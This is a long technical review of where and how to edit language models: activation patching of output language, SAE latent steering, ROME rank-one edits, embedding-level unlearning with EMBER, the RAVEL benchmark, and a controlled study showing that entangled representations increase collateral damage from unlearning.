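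Qian and Scherrer collected sentences that the model translated well in one direction but badly in another, for example well from Hindi to English but badly from Kashmiri to Chinese for a sentence with the same meaning. Each prompt ended with the name of the target language and a colon. They copied the residual stream at that last token from the successful run into the failing one, one layer at a time. They intervened only while the model produced its first new token, so any change later in the translation had to follow from that one edit.

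Such a patch could help by supplying either the content of the sentence or just a general signal to write English. To distinguish these, Qian and Scherrer compared four sources for the patch, called "donors". The table shows results for six pairs of directions in which only the successful run was meant to produce English. The gain is the increase in chrF++, which scores similarity to a correct English translation from 0 to 100 based on shared characters and words.

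| Donor | What the failing run receives | Gain at layer 15 | Gain at layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | Vector from the successful run on the same sentence | 8.0 | 28.5 |
| Shuffled | Vector from a successful run on a different sentence | 7.8 | 28.5 |
| Mean | Average of all successful vectors, rescaled to normal length | 5.8 | 31.8 |
| Mean difference | Its own vector, plus the successful average minus the failing average | 6.7 | 29.4 |

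Before layer 15, no donor had much effect. At layer 16, all four switched the output to English, and a vector from the wrong sentence did as well as one from the right sentence. Adding the same fixed vector every time also worked, so the switching signal doesn't depend on the content. About half of the sentences came from a single pair of directions, but the switch typically began between layers 15 and 17 in all six pairs, and 68–94% of the outputs ended up in English.

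### Content, then a specific language

To isolate content, Qian and Scherrer used seven pairs in which both runs had the same target language, so a patch couldn't help by changing the language. At layer 17, the matched donor improved the translation by 1.8 points, while the shuffled donor made it 2.4 points worse. At layer 16, their effects differed by only 0.4 points.

A multiple-choice reading test gave a clearer result. The researchers chose questions that the model answered correctly in one language but not in another, and patched from the first language into the second. With a matched patch, accuracy was 22% at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. With shuffled or mean donors, it stayed near 25%, the score expected from guessing.

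The experiment shows only when content at the last position starts to affect the answer, not when the model first represents that content. The words of the source sentence are at earlier positions, and the model may process them there in layers much earlier than 17.

Target languages other than English mostly took effect at layers 22 to 24. The patch worked more often when the two target languages were less alike. It changed up to 44% of outputs from Khmer to Chinese, but only 12% from Nynorsk, a written standard of Norwegian, to Swedish, and 8% from Ukrainian to Russian. So for the closely related languages, the patching estimate of layer 24 seems to be based on few sentences.

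The logit lens, a method that involves no patching, supports the same order. It applies the model's final output step to the vector in an earlier layer to get a provisional prediction. When the model translated from English into Nynorsk, the total probability of common English words such as *the* rose from about 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% near the end. When it translated into Russian, the probability of Cyrillic stayed at 10% or less up to layer 23, jumped to 38% at layer 24, and reached 97% by the last layer. The English source texts may have contributed to the English in the middle layers, but Qian and Scherrer cite a 2024 study that also found a bias towards English with prompts in other languages.

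They describe the default as favouring English and other widely used languages in the Latin script. They didn't test French, but it might fit that description, so the choice of French could take effect closer to layer 16 than to layer 24.

### The same order in two other models

Qian and Scherrer repeated the experiments on the base version of Qwen3.5-9B and on Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the layer at which each kind of information takes effect. The last row shows how accurately the available SAEs reconstruct the vector at the last token, where 1 is perfect.

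| | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| English default | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Specific target language | 24 | 28 | 24 |
| SAE reconstruction | 0.90–0.96 | 0.45–0.73 | 0.26–0.55 |

The order was the same in all three models, with content one layer after the English default. That gap is small, and in Llama it is also unclear, because the switch to English built up gradually over layers 10 to 13 and the matched donor already had a slight advantage at layer 13. The delay before a specific target language takes effect is much longer and doesn't depend on such fine distinctions.

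### The signal that sparse features miss

Qian and Scherrer then tried to control the output language with SAE latents. They first measured how well latents could describe the direction *r* between the failing and successful averages. If the columns of *X* are the decoder directions of the *k* highest-ranked latents, the share of *r* that they can reproduce is

$$R_k^2 = 1 - \frac{\min_\beta \lVert r - X\beta\rVert^2}{\lVert r\rVert^2}$$

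In Gemma, 50 latents reproduced 80% of the switch-to-English direction at layer 13 and 76% at layer 17. They reproduced only 48% at layer 15 and 54% at layer 16, where the direction starts to control the output. Using 100 latents at layer 15 raised the share to only 54%.

The researchers also edited the latents directly, removing those for the failing run's target language, adding those for English, or both. They had checked the chosen latents by hand, which reduces the risk of a misleading label but doesn't rule out absorption. The edits left the share of outputs in English at its original 0–5%, even with larger sets of latents or stronger edits, while the matched, mean and mean-difference donors raised it to 76–97%.

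The result was almost the reverse for closely related languages. At layers 24 and 25, fifty latents reproduced 91–95% of the difference between Swedish and Nynorsk, and between Russian and Ukrainian, but changing those latents at the last token didn't change the output language.

Qian and Scherrer conclude that a direction can be easy to describe with sparse features without controlling the output at that position, and can control the output without being easy to describe. The evidence for the first claim is weaker. With related languages, even replacing the whole vector changed only 6–7% of outputs, compared with 0–3% without an edit, so editing part of it could not be expected to do much. The choice between Swedish and Nynorsk may depend on other positions or on several layers together. They acknowledge both possibilities, and also that a better SAE might capture the switch to English.

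The latents were more useful for separating language from content. The researchers took the vector from a successful run and removed the latents that were active only for particular sentences. At layer 16, the edited vector still switched the output to English and scored 4.6 points higher than the original, but it scored 3.6 points lower at layer 17 and 18.5 points lower at layer 28. Removing the same amount of randomly chosen latents gave worse results at every layer. At least in Gemma, then, an edit at layer 16 can remove much of the sentence-specific information at the last position without disturbing the signal to write English.

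Qian and Scherrer's failure to switch languages with latents seems to conflict with *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025), where changing one latent in one layer of Gemma-2B or Gemma-9B moved the output from English to Chinese, Japanese, Spanish or French with a success rate of up to 90%. Suppressing French in the ICML paper also took only one latent. The models and directions of change differ, and Qian and Scherrer edited one position for one new token. A latent that has too little effect when changed once might succeed if it is changed at every token. Their negative result in Qwen is harder to interpret because Qwen's SAEs reconstruct the vector poorly, and in Llama the reconstruction was too poor to run the test.

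### Changing the default language

Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) developed Neural FOXP2, a method that makes Hindi or Spanish the default output language of LLaMA-3 8B. They look for latents that respond to the target language and raise the probability of its words. They then push those latents towards the target language and away from English in a block of low-to-middle layers.

To measure the default, Saha and colleagues subtract the total probability of English tokens from that of target-language tokens over the first few new tokens. The edit raised this difference from −0.55 to 0.30 for Hindi but barely made Spanish more likely. Editing outside the chosen layers raised the Hindi figure only to −0.34. These figures need some caution because the paper describes several of its control tests by what they should show.

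The limits stated in the paper also apply to other methods. Making Hindi the default doesn't make the model good at Hindi, and steering can't supply grammar or vocabulary that the model never learned. The paper also describes its edits as "not perfectly isolated", because changing even a few latents can affect several functions, and later layers can amplify the change. By the paper's account, changing the language with little measured harm therefore doesn't prove that language is a separate component.

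### A latent that recurs may have no effect

Someone editing a model might look for language controls among latents that respond consistently across languages. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, tested this with latents thought to start a translation. They varied the source language, the target language and the language of the instruction, and found 22 latents in Gemma 2 2B and 22 in Gemma 3 4B that recurred in all four of their initial settings.

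Nguyen and colleagues then doubled each latent or set it to zero. In each model, only one latent consistently improved translations when doubled and made them worse when set to zero. The others had small or inconsistent effects. In Gemma 2, doubling the effective latent raised translation quality in all 23 settings they later tried, by 1.0 to 7.5 points on COMET, an automatic quality score. They tested the latents one at a time, so some of the others might matter in combination.

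The results also show why output language can be a misleading measure. Setting the effective latent in Gemma 2 to zero raised the share of English-to-Chinese outputs that a language identifier did not confidently classify as Chinese from 36% to 53%. In one example, the model stopped translating and described the text in English. If the company counted only French replies, it could mistake an edit that disrupts the task for one that suppresses French.

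### Reading French early and choosing it later

A property may need to be edited in a different layer from the one where it is easiest to read. French, for example, is easiest to read in the first layers, where the tokens already reveal the language, but those layers mainly reveal the language of the input. In the three models that Qian and Scherrer tested, the English default took effect 41–56% of the way through the network, and a specific target language took effect 71–88% of the way through.

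Even if a model selects its output language in late layers, edits to earlier layers can still change it. Neural FOXP2 changed the output language by editing low-to-middle layers. The company's assistant may also select the language at a different depth, because a translation prompt names the target language, whereas an assistant often has to infer it from the customer's message.

Customers who write in French usually get replies in French, so input and output language are correlated, as French and accents are. To find a direction for the output language alone, the company could compare French and English replies to questions in the same language.

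## Editing early layers compared with editing later ones

An editor who has found a direction for French or for the plural still has to choose the layer in which to remove it. Suppose the edit adds a vector δ to the residual stream after layer *k*. In a model with *L* layers, the final stream becomes

$$h'_L = h_L + \delta + \sum_{j=k+1}^{L} (\Delta a_j + \Delta m_j)$$

where $\Delta a_j$ and $\Delta m_j$ are the changes in the outputs of attention and the MLP at layer *j*, which occur because their inputs have changed. In a 32-layer model, an edit after layer 3 can alter 58 of these outputs, and an edit after layer 30 can alter only four. After the last layer, the sum is empty and the edit affects only the prediction.

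Later layers can also restore what the edit removed. If the plural is removed from *chats*, attention can copy it back from *Les*. Editing every position prevents this, but later layers may still infer the number from the identity of the word, as BERT's later layers did with the part of speech in the experiments by Elazar and colleagues.

An early edit can therefore affect every later use of a feature, including ones the editor wanted to keep. If the company removed French after layer 3, the edit could change both how the model reads *chat* and which language it replies in. A late edit can change the language of the reply, which forms in the middle and later layers of the models that Qian and Scherrer tested. But it leaves the earlier uses of French in place, so it can suppress French without removing it.

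### Following the plural through BERT

Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, tested how layer and position affect an edit to grammatical number. They gave BERT-base sentences such as *The author that the teachers admire … happy*, with the verb hidden, and checked whether it preferred *is* or *are*. Using INLP on the vectors of subjects, they found eight perpendicular directions $b_j$ that encode number. They then changed each vector *h* to

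$$\tilde h = h - \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{8} \lambda_j b_j$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the component of *h* along $b_j$. Setting α to 1 would delete these components. Hao and Linzen mostly used 5, which reverses each component and makes it four times as large, so that a singular subject should look strongly plural.

Editing every position at layer 8 lowered accuracy from 91.7% to 15.4%, while editing only the subject's position lowered it to 57.5%. The difference came from sentences with a second cue to the subject's number, such as *The author that admires the teacher is happy*, where *admires* also shows that the author is singular. Editing the subject alone had no effect in these sentences. In sentences where only the subject showed the number, editing its position in any layer up to layer 6 brought accuracy close to zero.

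Editing both the subject and *admires* had no effect either. Hao and Linzen conclude that BERT spreads the number to further positions when there are several cues. Another possible reason is that *admires* encodes its number along different directions from the ones they had fitted to subjects. Their results in layers 10–12 show that directions can differ between positions. Directions fitted to the subject had no effect in those layers, even when applied at every position, but directions fitted at the hidden verb reduced accuracy to 7.6% at layer 12. Moving an edit to a later layer may therefore require a new direction as well as a new position.

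The edit had few side effects on other words. Applying it to words other than nouns and verbs did not make BERT worse at predicting them, whereas the same edit along eight random directions multiplied perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 52.8. This is one of the cleaner results for any linguistic property. But the test left out nouns and verbs, the words most likely to lose other information along with their grammatical number, and all the sentences followed one template.

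A late edit also lets the editor check first whether the edit is needed. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) describes such a check for newer text-generating models. Before each new token, the model runs once without an edit. The method then flips the grammatical number at the last position only if *is*, *are*, *was* and *were* together have enough probability.

### One topic at three depths

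A course project on Gemma-2-2B made a small direct comparison of depths by ablating one SAE latent related to Harry Potter in layer 3, 20 or 25 (the last layer). GPT-4 then graded each of the model's continuations from 0 to 3 for familiarity with the books. The familiarity column gives the average grade, rescaled from 0 to 1, and the other columns give the prediction error on three kinds of text.

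| Layer of the ablated latent | Familiarity | Web text | Wikipedia | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.177 | 2.44 | 2.55 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 2.93 | 3.19 | 1.42 |
| 20 | 0.008 | 2.88 | 3.59 | 1.37 |
| 25 | 0.012 | 2.77 | 3.22 | 1.39 |

The project concludes that depth made no difference to the removal but that the early edit did more general damage. The web text column supports this, but on Wikipedia the edit at layer 20 did the most damage, and the edits at layers 3 and 25 did about as much as each other.

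All three increases in error also look too large to come from losing a single Harry Potter latent. The SAE's imperfect reconstruction could explain part of them, but the project reports no run with only the SAE attached that would test this. The project also used only one hand-picked latent per layer, and the layer 3 latent's label mentions Prince Harry and Meghan Markle. The comparison is therefore weak evidence for the expected trade-off.

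### From activations to weights

These edits all change activations while the model runs, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without them. A weight edit changes the stored model. Some activation edits have an exact equivalent in the weights. If an MLP's last matrix is *W* and its input is *x*, projecting a direction *v* of length 1 out of the output gives

$$(I - vv^\top)(Wx) = \big((I - vv^\top)W\big)x$$

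so the editor can replace *W* with the matrix in the large brackets. To keep *v* out of the stream altogether, they would have to do the same to the embedding table and to everything else that adds to the stream. An edit that acts only when an SAE latent fires has no such simple equivalent.

Most methods for editing weights were developed to change facts. The best known is ROME (rank-one model editing), which *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing* (Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues, 2025) describes in two steps.

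In the first step, causal tracing, researchers look for the layer that matters most to the fact. For *The Space Needle is in the city of*, they add random noise to the embeddings of *Space Needle*. In one example, this reduced the probability of *Seattle* from 0.923 to 0.001. They then copy activations from a run without noise into the noisy one, a few layers at a time, and measure how much of the probability returns.

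The second step edits the last matrix *W* of an MLP in the chosen layer. ROME treats *W* as a memory that turns a key *k*, the list of neuron activations, into a value *Wk*, the vector that the MLP adds to the stream. The editor takes the key $k_*$ for *Space Needle*, finds a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer *Rome*, and computes

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

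where *C* records how keys vary together in ordinary text. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key *k*, the output changes by

$$(k_*^\top C^{-1} k)\,\Lambda$$

The change always points along Λ, so the edit has rank one. The size of the change depends on how much *k* resembles $k_*$. The edit does not affect keys for which the bracketed term is zero.

### Where researchers trace a fact and where they can edit it

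In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether an edit works best in the layer where tracing locates the fact. They used 652 facts in GPT-J, a 28-layer model with six billion parameters. They edited each fact in each of nine layers and compared the success of the edit with the tracing effect for that fact at that layer.

The tracing effect and editing success were almost unrelated. At layer 6, which ROME usually edits in GPT-J, their correlation was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

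The choice of layer matters less than those percentages suggest. Hase and colleagues found that ROME's average success was above 96% in every layer they tried except the last, so much of the explained variation probably comes from failure in the last layer. The near-perfect scores in the other layers also left little variation for tracing to explain. But the results were similar with fine-tuning and other editing methods, and when they tried to erase facts instead of replacing them. Across four such variants of the task, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

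They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model accumulates in others. This is plausible because the residual stream is a sum, so a large enough vector from any layer can outweigh the rest. Their erasure test measured suppression, since they only checked whether the true answer became less probable. An edit can pass this test by outweighing a fact's original contribution without removing it from the stream.

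Later results partly support this. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that causal tracing located the Eiffel Tower's connection to Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) compares editing each fact at its own best layer with editing all facts at the best single layer, using a variant of ROME on three models and five data sets. The single layer usually did nearly as well. The clearest exceptions were on a set of biographies. In Gemma 3 12B, for example, the single layer scored 0.85 on that set, compared with 0.93 when each fact was edited at its own best layer. The best single layer was in a different part of the network in each model, so an editor can't use the same depth for every model.

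Datta and colleagues also propose a faster, gradient-based way to find this layer, which mostly beat causal tracing. Edits at the layers it chose were more successful than edits at random layers in all three models, but in GPT-2 XL and Gemma 3 12B they also changed slightly more unrelated answers.

Two studies of other kinds of model found a closer link between tracing and editing. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that edits were better and more specific at layers and words with larger tracing effects. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. The correlation between tracing and editing success across layers was 0.98 in one model, LLaDA, but only 0.33 in another, Dream.

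These results don't necessarily contradict those of Hase and colleagues, who compared individual facts. A comparison of whole layers tests whether tracing finds a good region of the network on average. Tracing may do that in some models without helping to choose the layer for a particular fact.

Very late edits can also generalise less well. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), edits to the last three layers of a Gemma 3 model scored 70.9 on a hard test of generalisation, compared with 75.0 for layers chosen by tracing. The paper's explanation is that edits so close to the output fit only superficial associations. The late edits scored slightly higher on the matching test of whether other content stays unchanged, 19.8 compared with 17.4. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) leaves the last layers unedited to keep the model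 stable.

### Editing agreement as if it were a fact

Nearly all of this concerns facts, and *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) cautions that the same patterns may not apply to other things a model learns. The most relevant test for linguistic properties is *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which applied two fact-editing methods to grammar.

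The first method tries to identify "knowledge neurons", a handful of MLP neurons that supposedly store a fact. It scores each neuron by how strongly the probability of the right word depends on it. Niu and colleagues used it on sentences in which BERT had to choose between words such as *that* and *those* before a noun. One neuron stood out for *this* and *that*, and another for *these* and *those*. Both were near the top of the network, in the same layers where the method finds neurons for facts.

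Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words less likely and most singular words more likely. The effect extended to words the researchers hadn't used to find the neuron, such as *both* and *several*, and to *scattered*, which is not grammatically plural but often comes before plural nouns. Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

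The shifts in probability rarely changed BERT's choice. BERT chose the right word in every sentence of the main test before the edit, and in 94.8% of them afterwards. In three related tests, accuracy fell by only 2 to 3 percentage points. The neurons clearly contribute to agreement, but most of the evidence BERT uses must be elsewhere.

This fits with Hao and Linzen, who reversed most of BERT's verb choices by editing eight directions at every position. The comparison is loose because they studied verbs, and because they reversed and enlarged the signal, which is a stronger edit than deleting it. Even so, someone looking for grammatical number in BERT seems more likely to find it in a small set of directions than in a single neuron.

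Niu and colleagues used the second method, ROME, to edit GPT-2 XL so that it continued *The authors near the taxi drivers* with *is* instead of *are*. The edited model also used *is* after *The authors near the dancers*, but it still used a plural verb after *The pilots near the taxi drivers*. Edits to facts were just as narrow. After an edit that made the model recommend a lawyer for a *toothache*, it still recommended a dentist for *tooth pain*.

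Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs store patterns of word use, which don't amount to knowledge of either facts or grammar. The failure with *pilots* supports this less than it seems to, because ROME's formula ties the edit to the key for *authors*, and *pilots* has a different key, so the edit worked as designed. To change agreement in general, an editor would need a key that all plural subjects share, and nobody tested that here. The experiment does show that an edit can turn a plural verb into a singular one in a test sentence without changing how the model handles plurals.

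### What else a rank-one edit changes

ROME may be too narrow for grammar, but it also has side effects. To measure them, Takahashi and colleagues trained small models with GPT-2's architecture on invented facts, so that the researchers knew everything the models had learned. Each fact consisted of a subject, a relation and an object, each one token long. The models had 6, 12 or 24 layers, and ROME edited the first layer of each.

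The edits nearly always produced the new answer. At least 99% of facts with the same relation but a different subject survived, but only 17–57% of other facts about the edited subject did, depending on the model. For example, after an edit that places the Space Needle in Rome, the model would probably still give the same locations for other towers, but it could give a different height and architect for the Space Needle.

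Word order helps to explain this. The relation comes after the subject, so the first MLP receives the same key at the subject's position for every fact about that subject, and an edit to one fact changes the MLP's output for all the others. Takahashi and colleagues did find that the edit altered this output more for facts with the same subject than for facts with the same relation. In one 24-layer model, however, the average changes were 5.9 and 4.7, far too close to explain on their own why only 17% of the same-subject facts survived while nearly all of the same-relation facts did.

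For both sets of invented facts, the share that survived fell as model depth increased from 6 to 24 layers. This fits the idea that more layers after the edit create more chances for damage, but deeper models also differ in other ways.

In models where some subjects had many more connections than others, edits to well-connected subjects did more damage, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.94. Part of the reason may be that a subject with more facts has more facts for an edit to damage. A surface property is an extreme case of a well-connected subject. If someone built a rank-one edit around a key for "plural", that key would be active for thousands of words.

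### Editing the embedding table

The earliest weights that can be edited are those in the embedding table. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, argue that methods for erasing a topic, such as Harry Potter, leave too much of it behind because they edit only the MLPs. Their method, EMBER, also edits the input embeddings.

EMBER collects the tokens that occur in 300 sentences about the topic and 300 unrelated ones. It approximates their embeddings as sums of shared directions, much as an SAE does with activations, and allows each direction to contribute to only 1% of the tokens. It then selects directions that belong mainly to tokens found only in the topic's sentences, and a language model checks the selection. For each such token *t*, the edit is

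$$e_t \leftarrow e_t - \delta \sum_{i \in F} Y_{i,t}\, z_i$$

where *F* is the set of selected directions, $z_i$ is one of them, and $Y_{i,t}$ is how much of it the token's embedding contains. Here δ is a number that sets the strength of the edit. At δ = 1, the edit subtracts exactly the estimated contribution. Suslik and colleagues found that larger values often worked better.

They tested models on 18 topics with multiple-choice questions, where guessing gets 25% right. They then trained each edited model on a few paragraphs about the topic and tested it again, to see how easily the knowledge returned. RMU, CRISP and SNMF are three ways of editing the MLPs. These are the average percentages of correct answers for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

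| Edit | After the edit | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4 | – |
| RMU | 22.8 | 70 |
| RMU and EMBER | 22.2 | 47 |
| CRISP | 36.9 | 76 |
| CRISP and EMBER | 26.9 | 52 |
| SNMF and EMBER | 29.1 | 35 |

In the two RMU rows, editing the embeddings seemed to add nothing before relearning, but afterwards it made a difference of 23 percentage points. An edit to the MLPs can therefore pass a test of the output while leaving information in the embeddings that makes the topic easy to relearn. On average across methods and models, adding EMBER also lowered accuracy on the topic by 8.1 points and reduced the harm to knowledge of similar topics. The benefit was less consistent on questions where the models had to write their own answers. In Gemma-2-2B, adding EMBER to CRISP raised accuracy on these questions from 2.1% to 10.1%, still far below the original 52.3%.

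It is less clear that EMBER works by removing information. Used alone, it reduced Llama's accuracy to 45.8%. Replacing the same tokens' embeddings with the average embedding, which deletes everything specific to each token, reduced it only to 69.6%. Suslik and colleagues attribute EMBER's larger effect to its choice of direction. Since EMBER can subtract more than a token's embedding contains, some of this effect may come from pushing the embedding away from the topic, so that the model misreads the question.

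EMBER changed at most 174 tokens in Llama, and the damage was concentrated in tokens closely tied to the erased topic. After the researchers erased Valentine's Day, Llama could still describe the scent of a *rose*, but it treated *romance* as a musical style and fell into a repetitive loop when asked for a *romantic* film. Editing only the MLPs also did the most damage around words closely tied to the topic.

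Editing the output embeddings, which turn the final vector into a score for each token, did much more damage than editing the input embeddings. In early experiments, even small changes severely degraded the text. This is an exception to the idea that later edits do less damage, and Suslik and colleagues suggest that it happens because the output embeddings directly determine every prediction. Because of the damage, they left the output embeddings unchanged. In models that use the same table for input and output, such as Gemma, someone with the weights could therefore undo the edit by copying the intact output table back to the input.

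Suslik and colleagues expect an edit to English tokens to leave the topic accessible through other languages. Applying EMBER to a language itself would probably be harder. EMBER edits only tokens that are absent from the unrelated text, so if that text were in English, it would skip *chat*, *pain* and *ment*, which also occur in English. It would edit the tokens found only in French, which the company's assistant needs to understand its customers.

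## Measuring the damage and testing whether entanglement causes it

Suppose the company has edited its model and the assistant now replies only in English. The model may also have stopped understanding French or become worse at Spanish, and an hour of fine-tuning might bring the French replies back. Counting French replies wouldn't reveal any of these problems. A proper check of a targeted removal needs at least six measurements.

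| Measurement | What the company could do | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| The property in the output | Count French replies to many kinds of prompt | Whether the edit suppresses French |
| Linear and nonlinear probes | Train new probes for French at the edited layer and at later ones | Whether information survives or later layers rebuild it |
| The closest related properties | Test French comprehension, Spanish replies, accents and names | Whether the edit damages features mixed with French |
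| General ability | Measure prediction error on ordinary English text | Whether the damage is broad |
| A random edit of equal size | Repeat the other tests after a random edit | Whether the effects are specific to French |
| Brief retraining | Fine-tune on a little French and count replies again | How easily the behaviour returns |

The company only needs suppression, so probes that still find French after the edit are no sign of failure.

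The random edit should change the activations about as much as the real one does. Matching only the number of deleted directions is not enough, since in BERT the random edit then changed the activations more than INLP did.

Properties related to the removed one need their own score, because an average can hide their loss. In *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) give an example from an image classifier that sorts pictures into broad groups such as fish. When they used an existing method called DELETE to make it forget aquarium fish, its accuracy on those fish fell from 90% to under 1%. Average accuracy on all the other pictures fell only from 85% to about 79%, but accuracy on the four other kinds of fish fell from 80% to 3%.

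### A benchmark for changing one attribute and sparing the rest

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that scores the intended change and the side effects together. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, with four to six attributes for each type, such as a city's country, language and continent.

The test transfers an attribute instead of deleting it. Researchers run the model on a sentence about Tokyo, take the part of the activation that supposedly encodes the continent, and copy it into a run about Paris. The model should now complete *Paris is in the continent of* with *Asia*, but still complete *People in Paris speak* with *French*. The Cause score is how often the target attribute changes as intended, and the Iso score is how often the other attributes stay the same. The overall score is their average.

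The best methods in the comparison were versions of distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS learns a set of perpendicular directions, the rows of a matrix *W*, and copies only the part of the activation that lies along them:

$$h' = (I - W^\top W)\,h_{\text{Paris}} + W^\top W\,h_{\text{Tokyo}}$$

It trains *W* so that the copy produces the intended answer. A multi-task version, MDAS, also trains *W* to leave the answers about other attributes unchanged. These are the scores for Llama 2-7B, in percent, on cities, verbs and other entities held out from training.

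| What the method copies | All five types | Cities | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 48.6 | 52.8 | 48.1 |
| Directions found by an adversarial linear probe | 48.8 | 48.9 | 41.9 |
| Directions found by DAS | 56.5 | 62.1 | 51.8 |
| Directions found by MDAS | 60.1 | 73.4 | 49.5 |

An edit that did nothing would score close to 100 for Iso and close to 0 for Cause, or about 50 overall. On average, the SAE latents and the probe's directions did no better than that. Copying the whole vector scored only 40.5.

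Verbs are the part of RAVEL closest to linguistic form, and no method did much better on them than doing nothing. DAS transferred the past tense in 92% of cases but left the verb's other attributes unchanged in only 12%. MDAS left the other attributes unchanged in 88% of cases but transferred the past tense in only 1%.

This doesn't show that tense is hard to separate from the rest of a word. In RAVEL, the "past tense" of *expand* is the word *expanded*, so the value is different for each verb. A successful transfer from *seal* would make the model give *sealed* as the past tense of *expand* while still giving *expands* as its present-tense form. The model probably derives both forms from the verb's identity, so there may be no separate feature to transfer. A test of tense as a surface property would have to change *expands* to *expanded* and check that the verb stayed the same.

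The results also depended on depth. MDAS features for a city's country did not generalise to new cities in the early layers. Iso rose from about 0.5 to 0.8 between layers 8 and 16, and the best overall score came at layer 16, halfway through the network. Huang and colleagues conclude that attributes gradually separate across layers. This is a reason to be wary of early edits, but it may not apply to a city's spelling, which is available from the start, because the model has to retrieve the country.

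Some pairs of attributes remained mixed even at the best layer. None of the five supervised methods could separate a city's country from its language, although language and continent could be separated.

Later work has mostly used RAVEL to compare SAEs. *SAEBench* (2025) trains a mask to select which latents to copy, whereas Huang and colleagues used a linear classifier. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), an SAE tested with a trained mask on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B scored 0.698 for Cause and 0.736 for Iso. These scores are hard to compare with the earlier, much lower SAE result, because the mask is trained on the task itself and the model is different.

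Reducing absorption doesn't seem to improve RAVEL scores. *C²R* (2026) describes a training constraint that lowers both absorption and feature splitting in SAEs, but the SAEs scored about the same on RAVEL.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on a broader set of tasks. DAS did best at isolating the variables a model uses, and SAE features did no better than the ordinary dimensions of the activation. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a follow-up competition that included RAVEL's questions about the country, continent and language of cities. The one team that entered this part used low-dimensional and nonlinear projections to improve on earlier results across the benchmark. This suggests that a single linear subspace doesn't always capture a variable well.

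### A controlled test of entanglement

A low RAVEL score shows that a method failed to separate two attributes, but not that entanglement in the model was the cause. To test whether it was, we need to compare models that differ in entanglement, with the same data and removal method. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) built such models in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. Unlearning means retraining a model to remove the influence of particular data, in this case biology articles.

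Six models, each with 254 million parameters and 16 layers, were trained on English Wikipedia. Biology articles, about 3.7% of the text, were to be forgotten. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the earth sciences formed an adjacent group, and all other articles were to be retained.

To separate biology from the rest, the researchers used selective gradient masking. In every layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. Training then depended on the article:

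- For a biology article, the whole network made the predictions, but only the reserved parameters learned from the errors.
- For a random 10% of the other articles, the researchers set the reserved part to zero, so the rest of the network had to learn to work without it.
- For the remaining 90%, all parameters learned in the ordinary way.

The researchers trained the six models with masking for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the steps. After training, they kept the reserved part in place and gave the unlearning methods no information about it.

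To measure entanglement, they averaged each passage's final-layer activations into one vector and scaled it to length 1. They then compared the cloud of points for biology with the cloud for retained text in three ways. The variance entanglement score compares the spread within each cloud with the distance between them. Maximum mean discrepancy measures the distance between the clouds' averages after a nonlinear transformation. The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both clouds onto 512 random directions, sorts the values along each direction, and compares the sorted lists.

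All three measures showed biology text separating from the other text as masking increased, with the largest change between 40% and 60%. Retained and adjacent text also separated, but only a quarter to a third as much. Wybitul and colleagues suspect this is because the adjacent articles contain some unlabelled biology.

They then applied three unlearning methods to every model. Weighted gradient ascent lowers the prediction error on retained text while raising it on biology:

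$$L = \mathrm{CE}(\text{retain}) - \lambda\,\mathrm{CE}_w(\text{forget})$$

CE is the average prediction error (cross-entropy), and the weighting *w* gives more influence to tokens that the model predicts confidently. Weight divergence regularisation uses no biology text. It trains on retained text while pushing the weights θ away from their original values θ₀:

$$L = \mathrm{CE}(\text{retain}) - \lambda\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\textstyle\sum_i(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2}$$

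Here *n* is the number of weights. The third method, RMU, pushes the activations for biology text at layer 7 towards random directions and keeps those for retained text near their original values. It changes only the MLPs in layers 5 to 7.

The table compares the most separated models with the one trained without masking, at the point where each method had raised the error on biology by 0.4. The damage is the increase in error relative to the same model before unlearning.

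| Method | Cost to retained text | Cost to adjacent text |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
| Weight divergence regularisation | 1.3 times lower | Slightly lower |
| RMU | About 4 times lower | No clear difference |

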